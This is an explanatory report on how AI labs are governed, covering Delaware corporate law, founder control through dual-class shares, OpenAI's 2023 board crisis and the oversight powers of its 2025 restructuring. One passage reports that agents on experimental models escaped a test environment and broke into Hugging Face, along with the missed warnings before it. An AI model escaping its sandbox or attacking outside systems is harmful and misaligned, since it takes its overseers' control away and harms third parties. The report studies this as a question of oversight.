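The same section protects a board that abolishes the committee. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A failure to balance properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict or the charter says it does.

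Under Section 367, stockholders can sue over how the board balances profit against other interests only if together they own at least 2% of the shares, which is $10 billion of stock in a private company worth $500 billion. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so going public would let many more investors sue a lab. Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the public sees the report only if the charter or bylaws require it, or if someone releases it.

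A PBC can also give up that status. The 2013 law that created the form required a two-thirds vote to leave it, and Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of that year's code, lists section 363 under the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required". Amendments in 2020 removed the special vote, and section 363 now covers only mergers involving nonprofits. A company can leave by amending its charter in the ordinary way, with a board resolution and a majority vote, unless the charter requires more. In the example, the founder and partner could not have abandoned the form under the old law because they have only 60%, but now they can. The lower threshold also applies to becoming a PBC, which makes the form less risky to try.

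The public can also learn late that a company has changed its rules. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began as a Nevada benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, but CNBC did not report the change until August 2025, after obtaining state records.

### Delaware has been changing its own law

The statute underlying companies' rules can also change. Delaware's constitution requires a vote of two-thirds of all members of each house to change the corporate code. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, a technical change to section 242 that took effect in August 2026, records that majority. Germany requires the same fraction to change its constitutional rules on military command. The requirement has been little obstacle in Delaware, where the legislature has passed two large changes since 2024 that concern founders' power.

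An agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, Ken Moelis, required his approval for many of the board's decisions. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery found that the agreement interfered with the board's power under section 141 to manage the company, as DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) recounts. The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which lets a company promise, in a contract with a current or prospective stockholder, not to act without the approval of a named person or body.

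Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the plaintiff had sued too late, nearly ten years after the signing, so the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid.

Section 122(18) could strengthen or weaken a division of power. A lab could sell one share to an independent safety institute and promise not to deploy certain models without the institute's approval. Neither the board nor any majority of stockholders could change or cancel the contract without the institute's consent. But a founder could use the same section to get a contract that stops the board from restricting the founder's access to the company's models. Neither contract could override the charter, and contract law governs the remedy for a breach, so a court might award money rather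 than order the company to stop. A private company would not have to publish either contract.

The other change, Senate Bill 21, became law on 25 March 2025 and concerns controlling stockholders. Under the earlier law, as the Delaware Supreme Court describes it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), courts examined whether a deal was entirely fair when a controlling stockholder got something from the company that the other stockholders did not. To avoid that scrutiny, the controller needed the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders. Under SB 21 either approval is enough, unless the controller is buying out the others. A stockholder with less than a third of the votes can now be a controlling stockholder only if they have a right to choose most of the board or belong to a group that has control. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery had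 found that Musk, with about 22% of the votes, controlled Tesla for the purpose of his pay deal.

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the new law six weeks after the governor signed it. He claimed that Clearway overpaid when it bought an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder for a final price of $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the minority stockholders had not voted on it. On 27 February 2026 the court upheld the act, including its application to deals made before it passed. The judges started by presuming that the act was constitutional, and did not rule on whether the deal was fair.

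SB 21 helps a founder more with a pay package than with abolishing a safety veto. It covers deals with the controller and acts that give the controller "a financial or other benefit" that other stockholders do not share. Sole use of a powerful model might count as such a benefit, but a plaintiff would have to persuade a court of that. Even then, the case could end if two directors whom the board considered independent had approved the act in good faith and without gross negligence. SB 21 still lets stockholders seek a court order when the company breaks its charter or bylaws. After 2025, a lab that wants a durable check therefore has more reason to write it into the charter than to rely on its founder's fiduciary duties.

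Cooley (2026), a law firm, writes that many observers saw Delaware's SB 21 as an attempt to win back companies that were considering leaving the state after recent court decisions. Potter Anderson, the firm that defended the act for the state, says officials also wanted to protect the fees that companies pay to incorporate there. No single lab can repeal Delaware's law, but the state earns money from companies that can leave, so lawmakers have a reason to listen to their complaints.

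### Moving to another state

A Delaware corporation whose leaders dislike the state's rules can reincorporate in another state. Before 2022, a direct conversion needed every stockholder's agreement, so companies usually merged into a new subsidiary in the other state, which required only a majority vote. Since 2022, a direct conversion has needed a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding votes.

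In the example, converting the company could undo the 85% rule. The founder and partner have the 60% needed to convert it, and could give it a new charter with no safety committee. As with a merger, the funds' ability to stop them would depend on whether the old charter's supermajority clause covered conversions.

Delaware's courts are unlikely to block such a move simply because it favours a controlling stockholder. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, where directors and controllers face less risk of being sued. The court reasoned that protection from hypothetical future lawsuits was not a special benefit to the controller.

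A company can change its state of incorporation quickly. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas two weeks after the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down his Tesla pay deal in January 2024.

### Founders who hold most of the votes

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders hold enough votes to elect the board without outside investors. They own dual-class stock, which typically gives founders and insiders 10 or even 20 votes a share, against one for ordinary investors (Fortune, 2026). Supporters argue that this lets founders pursue long-term plans without pressure from the stock market. Those plans could include an expensive safety programme. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in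 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Dual-class technology companies have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little financial reason to refuse these shares.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, held about 61% of the votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of the shares. The board can formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then replace the directors. The Oversight Board, an outside panel that Meta set up and funds, can reverse Meta's decisions on individual posts but has no authority over how the company develops AI.

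A lawsuit has restrained Zuckerberg before. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed issuing non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his stock and keep control. A committee of three outside directors approved the plan, and his own votes carried it at the stockholder meeting. Investors sued, and he dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. SB 21 would make their case harder, because a properly run committee's approval would now be enough to protect the plan. The investors would have to challenge the committee itself, and they had some evidence against it. Court filings showed that one of its members, the investor Marc Andreessen, had sent Zuckerberg private messages during the negotiations.

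Alphabet owns Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes in 2025, but neither held a majority alone. Both sit on the board, while Sundar Pichai runs the company. If one founder wanted something that the other opposed, he would need about half of the other shareholders' votes. Each founder therefore partly checks the other, but no internal body can overrule them when they agree.

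The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google, as DeepMind's owner, had no obligation to agree, and it ended the talks that year.

Control is most concentrated at SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. When SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, Musk had 85.1% of the combined votes because he held 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each (investingLive, 2026). An amended prospectus of 3 June put his share of the votes after the offering at more than 82% (JBizNews, *Going Public, Staying in Command*, 2026).

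The SpaceX board cannot dismiss its chief executive, Elon Musk. Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing a letter from fund overseers, that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he would have to vote against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, said in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* that this is "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX also uses an exemption for controlled companies, so it does not need a mostly independent board. If xAI had a safety committee with a veto, Musk could still vote its members out.

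Suing would also be difficult. SpaceX requires stockholders to take their claims to arbitration, which is usually private. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company bar investors who own less than 3% of its shares from suing on its behalf.

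## Why did OpenAI's board lose when it used its power in 2023?

OpenAI in 2023 was close to the opposite of SpaceX, where only Elon Musk can dismiss Musk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no shares in it directly, and a majority of the board could dismiss him at any time. The directors did so on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

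### A board that investors could not remove

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit controlled. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and staff were entitled to a share of the profits but could not vote for board members. Microsoft, which had invested or promised about $13 billion by 2023, had no board seat.

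The nonprofit had no stockholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so Altman could not replace a hostile board by winning shareholders' votes. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, noted that they could even halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified in 2026 that she had understood the organisation to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

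Investors who wanted to end the nonprofit's control thus needed the consent of people they could not replace. But the board was not wholly independent of management. Three of its six members ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They needed Sutskever's vote to outvote the other executives. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023, and if the board had replaced them, those four votes would not have been a majority.

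### Five days in November

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates the vote to 16 November, when the four directors also chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call the next day and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. The only reason given in the announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

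Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Altman worked from his house in San Francisco, where he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker profile quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

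On Sunday the directors found that Murati wanted Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 500 had signed by that morning, and more than 700 of about 770 had by the next day. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

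The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If Altman stayed away, the price might fall or the sale might collapse.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The directors won some concessions, including that neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat at first and that Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

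### What the directors could not replace

Formal power is the legal right to make a decision, while practical power is the ability to secure the money, equipment and work it depends on. The directors never lost their formal power. After they removed Altman and Brockman, four directors remained, so the other three could still outvote Sutskever when he changed sides. Some investors considered suing, but they had few legal rights over a nonprofit's board, and nobody could lawfully have forced the directors out.

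The board did not control the money, the computing capacity or the staff. Microsoft supplied the servers and provided much of its investment as credit for using them. The staff could resign whenever they liked.

The order of events suggests that the staff decided the outcome. By Sunday night the directors had faced two days of pressure from investors, and they responded by hiring Shear. They gave way within two days of the letter in which staff threatened to leave. But hundreds of people could credibly threaten to leave together only because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella said in an interview that week that it could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared.

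Microsoft's position also weakened the directors' most extreme option, which was to let the company be destroyed. According to the staff letter, they had told executives that this "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit board may well be entitled to take that view. But if OpenAI had collapsed, the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule the management.

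How freely the employees signed is disputed. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that people inside the company had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return with a new board or the destruction of OpenAI, and that some feared retaliation. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many of the staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft at all. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost, Sutskever testified that he had signed to try to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He also had a large financial interest in its survival, and by the time of the trial he estimated his stake at about $7 billion (ABC7 News, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Both motives gave him reason to sign, so his testimony cannot show how much each one mattered.

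The directors also came under legal pressure. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by arguing that directors who refused to resign would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. That argument fits an ordinary company much better than a nonprofit, whose directors owe their loyalty to its mission.

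### Why MacArthur's dismissal held

In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and the occupation of Japan. MacArthur had disregarded an order to clear public statements on policy with Washington. In March he had issued his own ultimatum to China while Truman was preparing to propose talks. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House read out a letter in which MacArthur criticised Truman's limits on the war.

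Truman handled MacArthur's dismissal badly. He had planned for the army secretary to deliver the news in person, but he feared a leak and announced it at one in the morning. MacArthur heard it from his wife, after an aide had caught it on the radio. In a Gallup poll, about two-thirds of Americans disapproved, and some Republicans talked of impeaching Truman. MacArthur addressed Congress and rode through New York in a huge parade, but he never got his command back.

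| | MacArthur, 1951 | Altman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | General Matthew Ridgway took over at once | Murati took over at once, then sought Altman's return |
| Pay | Congress had appropriated it | It depended on Microsoft and other investors |
| Duty to obey | Military law punished disobedience and desertion | Staff could refuse and resign |
| Another employer | None, and Truman had extended enlistments by a year | Microsoft offered jobs to everyone |
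| Reasons given | A statement with supporting documents | One sentence without examples |

OpenAI's directors named a successor the day they fired Altman, as Truman did when he fired MacArthur, but Murati used the post to press for a reversal. MacArthur's successor, Ridgway, had no authority to reinstate him. Truman had also spent several days consulting his defence secretary, his secretary of state and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who agreed that MacArthur should go. The public's disapproval mattered less because the people whose cooperation Truman needed had already accepted the decision.

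Toner has said that OpenAI's directors did not prepare in the same way because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan. Secrecy allowed them to hold the vote, but it left Murati, Microsoft and the staff to choose a side afterwards, while Altman was calling them.

The troops' duty to obey is probably the biggest difference. They would have had to follow Ridgway even if dismissing MacArthur had been a blunder. That duty comes from military law, and state ownership alone would not create it. Civilian engineers at a government lab could still resign, although a private rival could not easily hire them all and take over a licence to the lab's work.

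Founders can also lose their jobs for good at private companies. In June 2017 five large investors in Uber, who held about 40% of the votes, demanded that its co-founder Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive. He resigned, although no successor was ready. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but he did not get the job back. Like OpenAI's staff, Uber's employees could have left for rivals and had no special duty to obey. The main differences were that Uber's big investors wanted the founder out, while OpenAI's wanted him back, and that only a small minority of Uber's employees signed. A private company's board can dismiss a powerful chief executive if its investors support the decision, so it is a poor check on a danger that those investors are willing to accept.

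### Did the board simply make a bad decision?

Altman's defenders say that the directors lost because they acted without adequate reasons and explained themselves badly. Murati's trial testimony gave this argument some support, although she was critical of Altman. She accused him of telling different people opposite things and "creating chaos", but she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Shear, the directors' own choice as chief executive, reportedly threatened to leave unless they documented their reasons. Al-Sibai complained in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* that Toner was still declining, weeks later, to say publicly why the directors had acted.

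The directors have since given examples. Toner says that they learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single incident. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

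Altman disputes this interpretation. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* includes his response that OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release and did not expect what followed. ABC7 News reports his testimony that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, partly supported Toner by testifying that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the launch. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness.

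WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, conducted the most systematic inquiry. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors who oversaw the review owed their seats to the deal that had brought him back, which is a reason for caution, although the finding about discretion did not favour him.

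Even if the defenders are right about the directors' reasons, the reversal did not come from weighing them. Altman returned in November, almost four months before the review reached its conclusions, and most of the employees who signed the letter had not seen the evidence against him. A better case might have kept Murati and some of the staff on the directors' side, and perhaps changed the outcome. But however good the case was, the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given the staff reasons to side with Altman.

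The episode is weaker evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. WilmerHale and Shear both said that a disagreement over safety did not cause the dismissal, and employees might be more willing to support a board that showed them alarming test results. They might also resist, because halting a model would threaten revenue and the value of their shares. In either case, directors would first need to know about the danger. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the board had not received the information it needed to do its job.

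In November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote to remove Altman again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She argued that if our hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position. She and McCauley had written in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had shown the need for regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

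Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late that year, testified that she had worried the replacements lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The replacements had the same legal power to dismiss Altman, under rules that stayed in place until the 2025 restructuring.

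## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring fix in place, and who can undo it?

In December 2024, thirteen months after its board failed to keep Sam Altman out, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI's capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, but would have no more say over AI development than any other minority stockholder.

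The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California could try to stop the restructuring in court. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. A charity's beneficiaries can rarely sue its directors, so the attorney general does it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", since its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated at the same time.

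In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit's board had decided, after talks with both attorneys general, to keep control of the new PBC and take a large stake in it. Jennings's office says the two states prompted the reversal. Former employees were also campaigning against the plan, and Elon Musk was suing to block it, but their legal standing was less clear than the attorneys general's. OpenAI still wanted to convert, and according to the newsletter Obsolete, which first reported the letter, it told Bonta that its nonprofit governance had kept many potential investors away.

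### What Microsoft and the Foundation received

Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring, though it had never had a vote on the nonprofit's board. It agreed in October 2025 in exchange for about 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, worth roughly $135 billion, and new commercial terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud services.

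The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion, and employees and other investors hold 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment shortly before the restructuring closed.

In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two advocacy groups judged the final restructuring much better than the first proposal but weaker than the old structure.

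| | Before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls AI development? | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, with a Foundation veto on safety and security |
| What takes priority? | The mission | Nothing; directors balance profit and purpose | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Who gets profits above the investors' cap? | The nonprofit | All stockholders | All stockholders |
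| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the Foundation's other powers |
| What can attorneys general oversee? | The nonprofit's management of the whole business | Almost nothing in the business | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |

The attorneys general preserved more of the nonprofit's control than of its financial rights. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, which would have mattered most if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich. In its place, the Foundation has its shares and a warrant to receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Hedley and his co-signatories worry that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed in cases where the public would be safer if OpenAI waited.

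### Who appoints and removes the directors?

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, subject to about twenty conditions. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on similar terms, and OpenAI filed the PBC's charter with Delaware.

The Foundation's control depends on Class N shares, which only it holds. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation keeps those shares. The board can also remove directors, but the word "sole" does not apply to removal. Obsolete's report on the day of the deal described both powers as exclusive. Not For Private Gain found that Article V of the charter lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although investors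 cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, only the Class N holder could have removed its directors without cause.

Investors would find this power hard to use. If every share carries one vote, they hold 74% of the votes and would need about nine-tenths of those to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft could block a removal by abstaining, because the other investors and employees have only 47%. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The board had nine members in the autumn of 2026, so investors could remove three in a year and would need more than two years to remove them all. Still, a director who wanted to keep the seat might avoid angering a large investor.

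New share issues make removal slightly easier. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3% if OpenAI had issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. Investors would then need about 86% of their own votes for removal. Dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N shares rather than its ordinary shares.

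David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, pointed out that bylaws adopted in October 2025 also require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With eight non-employee directors, any three can now keep Altman in office. But the 2023 vote to dismiss him would have passed under the new rule, because all three outside directors voted against him and the executives' votes would not have counted. If a minority did protect him, the Foundation could also replace those directors.

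### What happens when safety conflicts with profit

On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors balance returns against the company's public purpose, as the directors of any PBC do. On safety and security, the charter requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. An investor who sued over a model delayed for safety reasons would have to argue against the company's charter. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the new PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the charter changed their default duties. The attorneys general obtained that change only for safety and security decisions, so it does not clearly cover other matters such as lobbying.

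OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend this clause, change its stated mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new stock that can vote for directors. The Foundation must also approve any change that singles out the Class N shares for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise", so the company cannot use a merger to get around the rule.

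The charter does not specify what counts as a safety question. Under the memorandum, every decision by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee counts as one, but the company has not published its own interpretation of the term. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. If the directors treated such a contract as ordinary business, they could weigh its revenue against the mission.

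The committee has the most direct power over models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee an "effective approval right" (the memorandum's term) over safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public.

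The power to halt a release protects the public from a dangerous product, but it does less to stop insiders from misusing a model they never release. The committee's wider authority covers OpenAI's safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could extend to internal use. But the committee can't object to a use it doesn't know about, and the memorandum guarantees its chair only the information that OpenAI Group's directors receive, plus anything else shared with them about safety.

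### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's board had eleven members after September 2026, and nine of them made up the entire board of OpenAI Group. So when the Foundation reviews the company's decisions, most of the reviewers also helped make them.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together. This defense has some merit. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they had lacked the information to do their job, and members of the company's board get that information. Directors who had approved the company's plans might also find it easier to win over investors and staff if they later had to stop a project.

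The memorandum relies on legal duties to keep the two roles apart. A director acting for the Foundation owes loyalty to the mission and the public, while one acting for OpenAI Group also owes duties to the company and its stockholders. Directors who hold both roles must take annual training on the difference, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only employee on that board. In September 2026, before the Foundation's eleventh director joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of its ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards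 in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. These ties mean that a majority of the people who could stop a profitable model may gain from OpenAI's growth, directly or through their own companies, though they don't prove that any director has voted wrongly.

The memorandum also required a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, in addition to Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, some weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and notes that it came during an uproar over safety. Even so, Christiano's background gives the board expertise that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, had feared it lacked. Two directors out of eleven cannot pass a resolution alone, but they can question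 the company's plans without having already approved them.

### What the committee did in its first year

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review, and he recalled no resistance from the company. This is the best public evidence that the veto is real. Nobody has said publicly which models the committee delayed or why, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever held out against a strong commercial interest.

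A harder test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was not trying to release escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, describes several missed chances to prevent the break-in. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. The company took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

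By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Either it knew and did not use its veto, or did not use it effectively, or it lacked the information it needed to use it. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but that work takes time and the committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it had not announced a chief executive or any staff to oversee the company.

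Under the memorandum, the Foundation can demand staff, research access and other services from OpenAI Group free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. OpenAI Group therefore cannot easily deny the Foundation these resources, but the board has to ask for them. Taylor, the Foundation's chair, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation could supervise without doing any itself, but his answer still suggests that he thinks of the Foundation mainly as a donor.

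### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, argued that its leaders had betrayed the charity. Obsolete reported that the judge thought she could block the restructuring if he had standing. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the restructuring was faithful to the charity's purpose. That left the attorneys general best placed to raise the question in court. The trial also revealed the committee's two delays and the new rule on dismissing the chief executive.

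California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after opening a formal investigation in September. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It names both OpenAI Group and the Foundation as defendants, so the state is seeking to hold the Foundation responsible along with the company it supervises. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

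OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. A prosecutor could bring either against a lab that had never been a charity, so an attorney general apparently does not need the Foundation to punish unsafe testing. The restructuring conditions should make it easier for the state to learn what OpenAI is doing, because senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Yet according to The Vanguard USA, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with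 little more than public information and redacted documents. If that is right, regular meetings have not given the state the facts it wanted.

### How a stock market listing could change the balance

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI because it would need so much capital (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In August 2026, finance chief Sarah Friar told employees that the company would be public in 2027, if not sooner.

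Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Buyers of ordinary shares could not vote for directors unless the Foundation agreed to let them, and the Foundation would have to notify California before giving up its right to appoint directors. But OpenAI could ask the Foundation for changes as part of the listing, and nine of the people considering the request for the Foundation would also be running OpenAI. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

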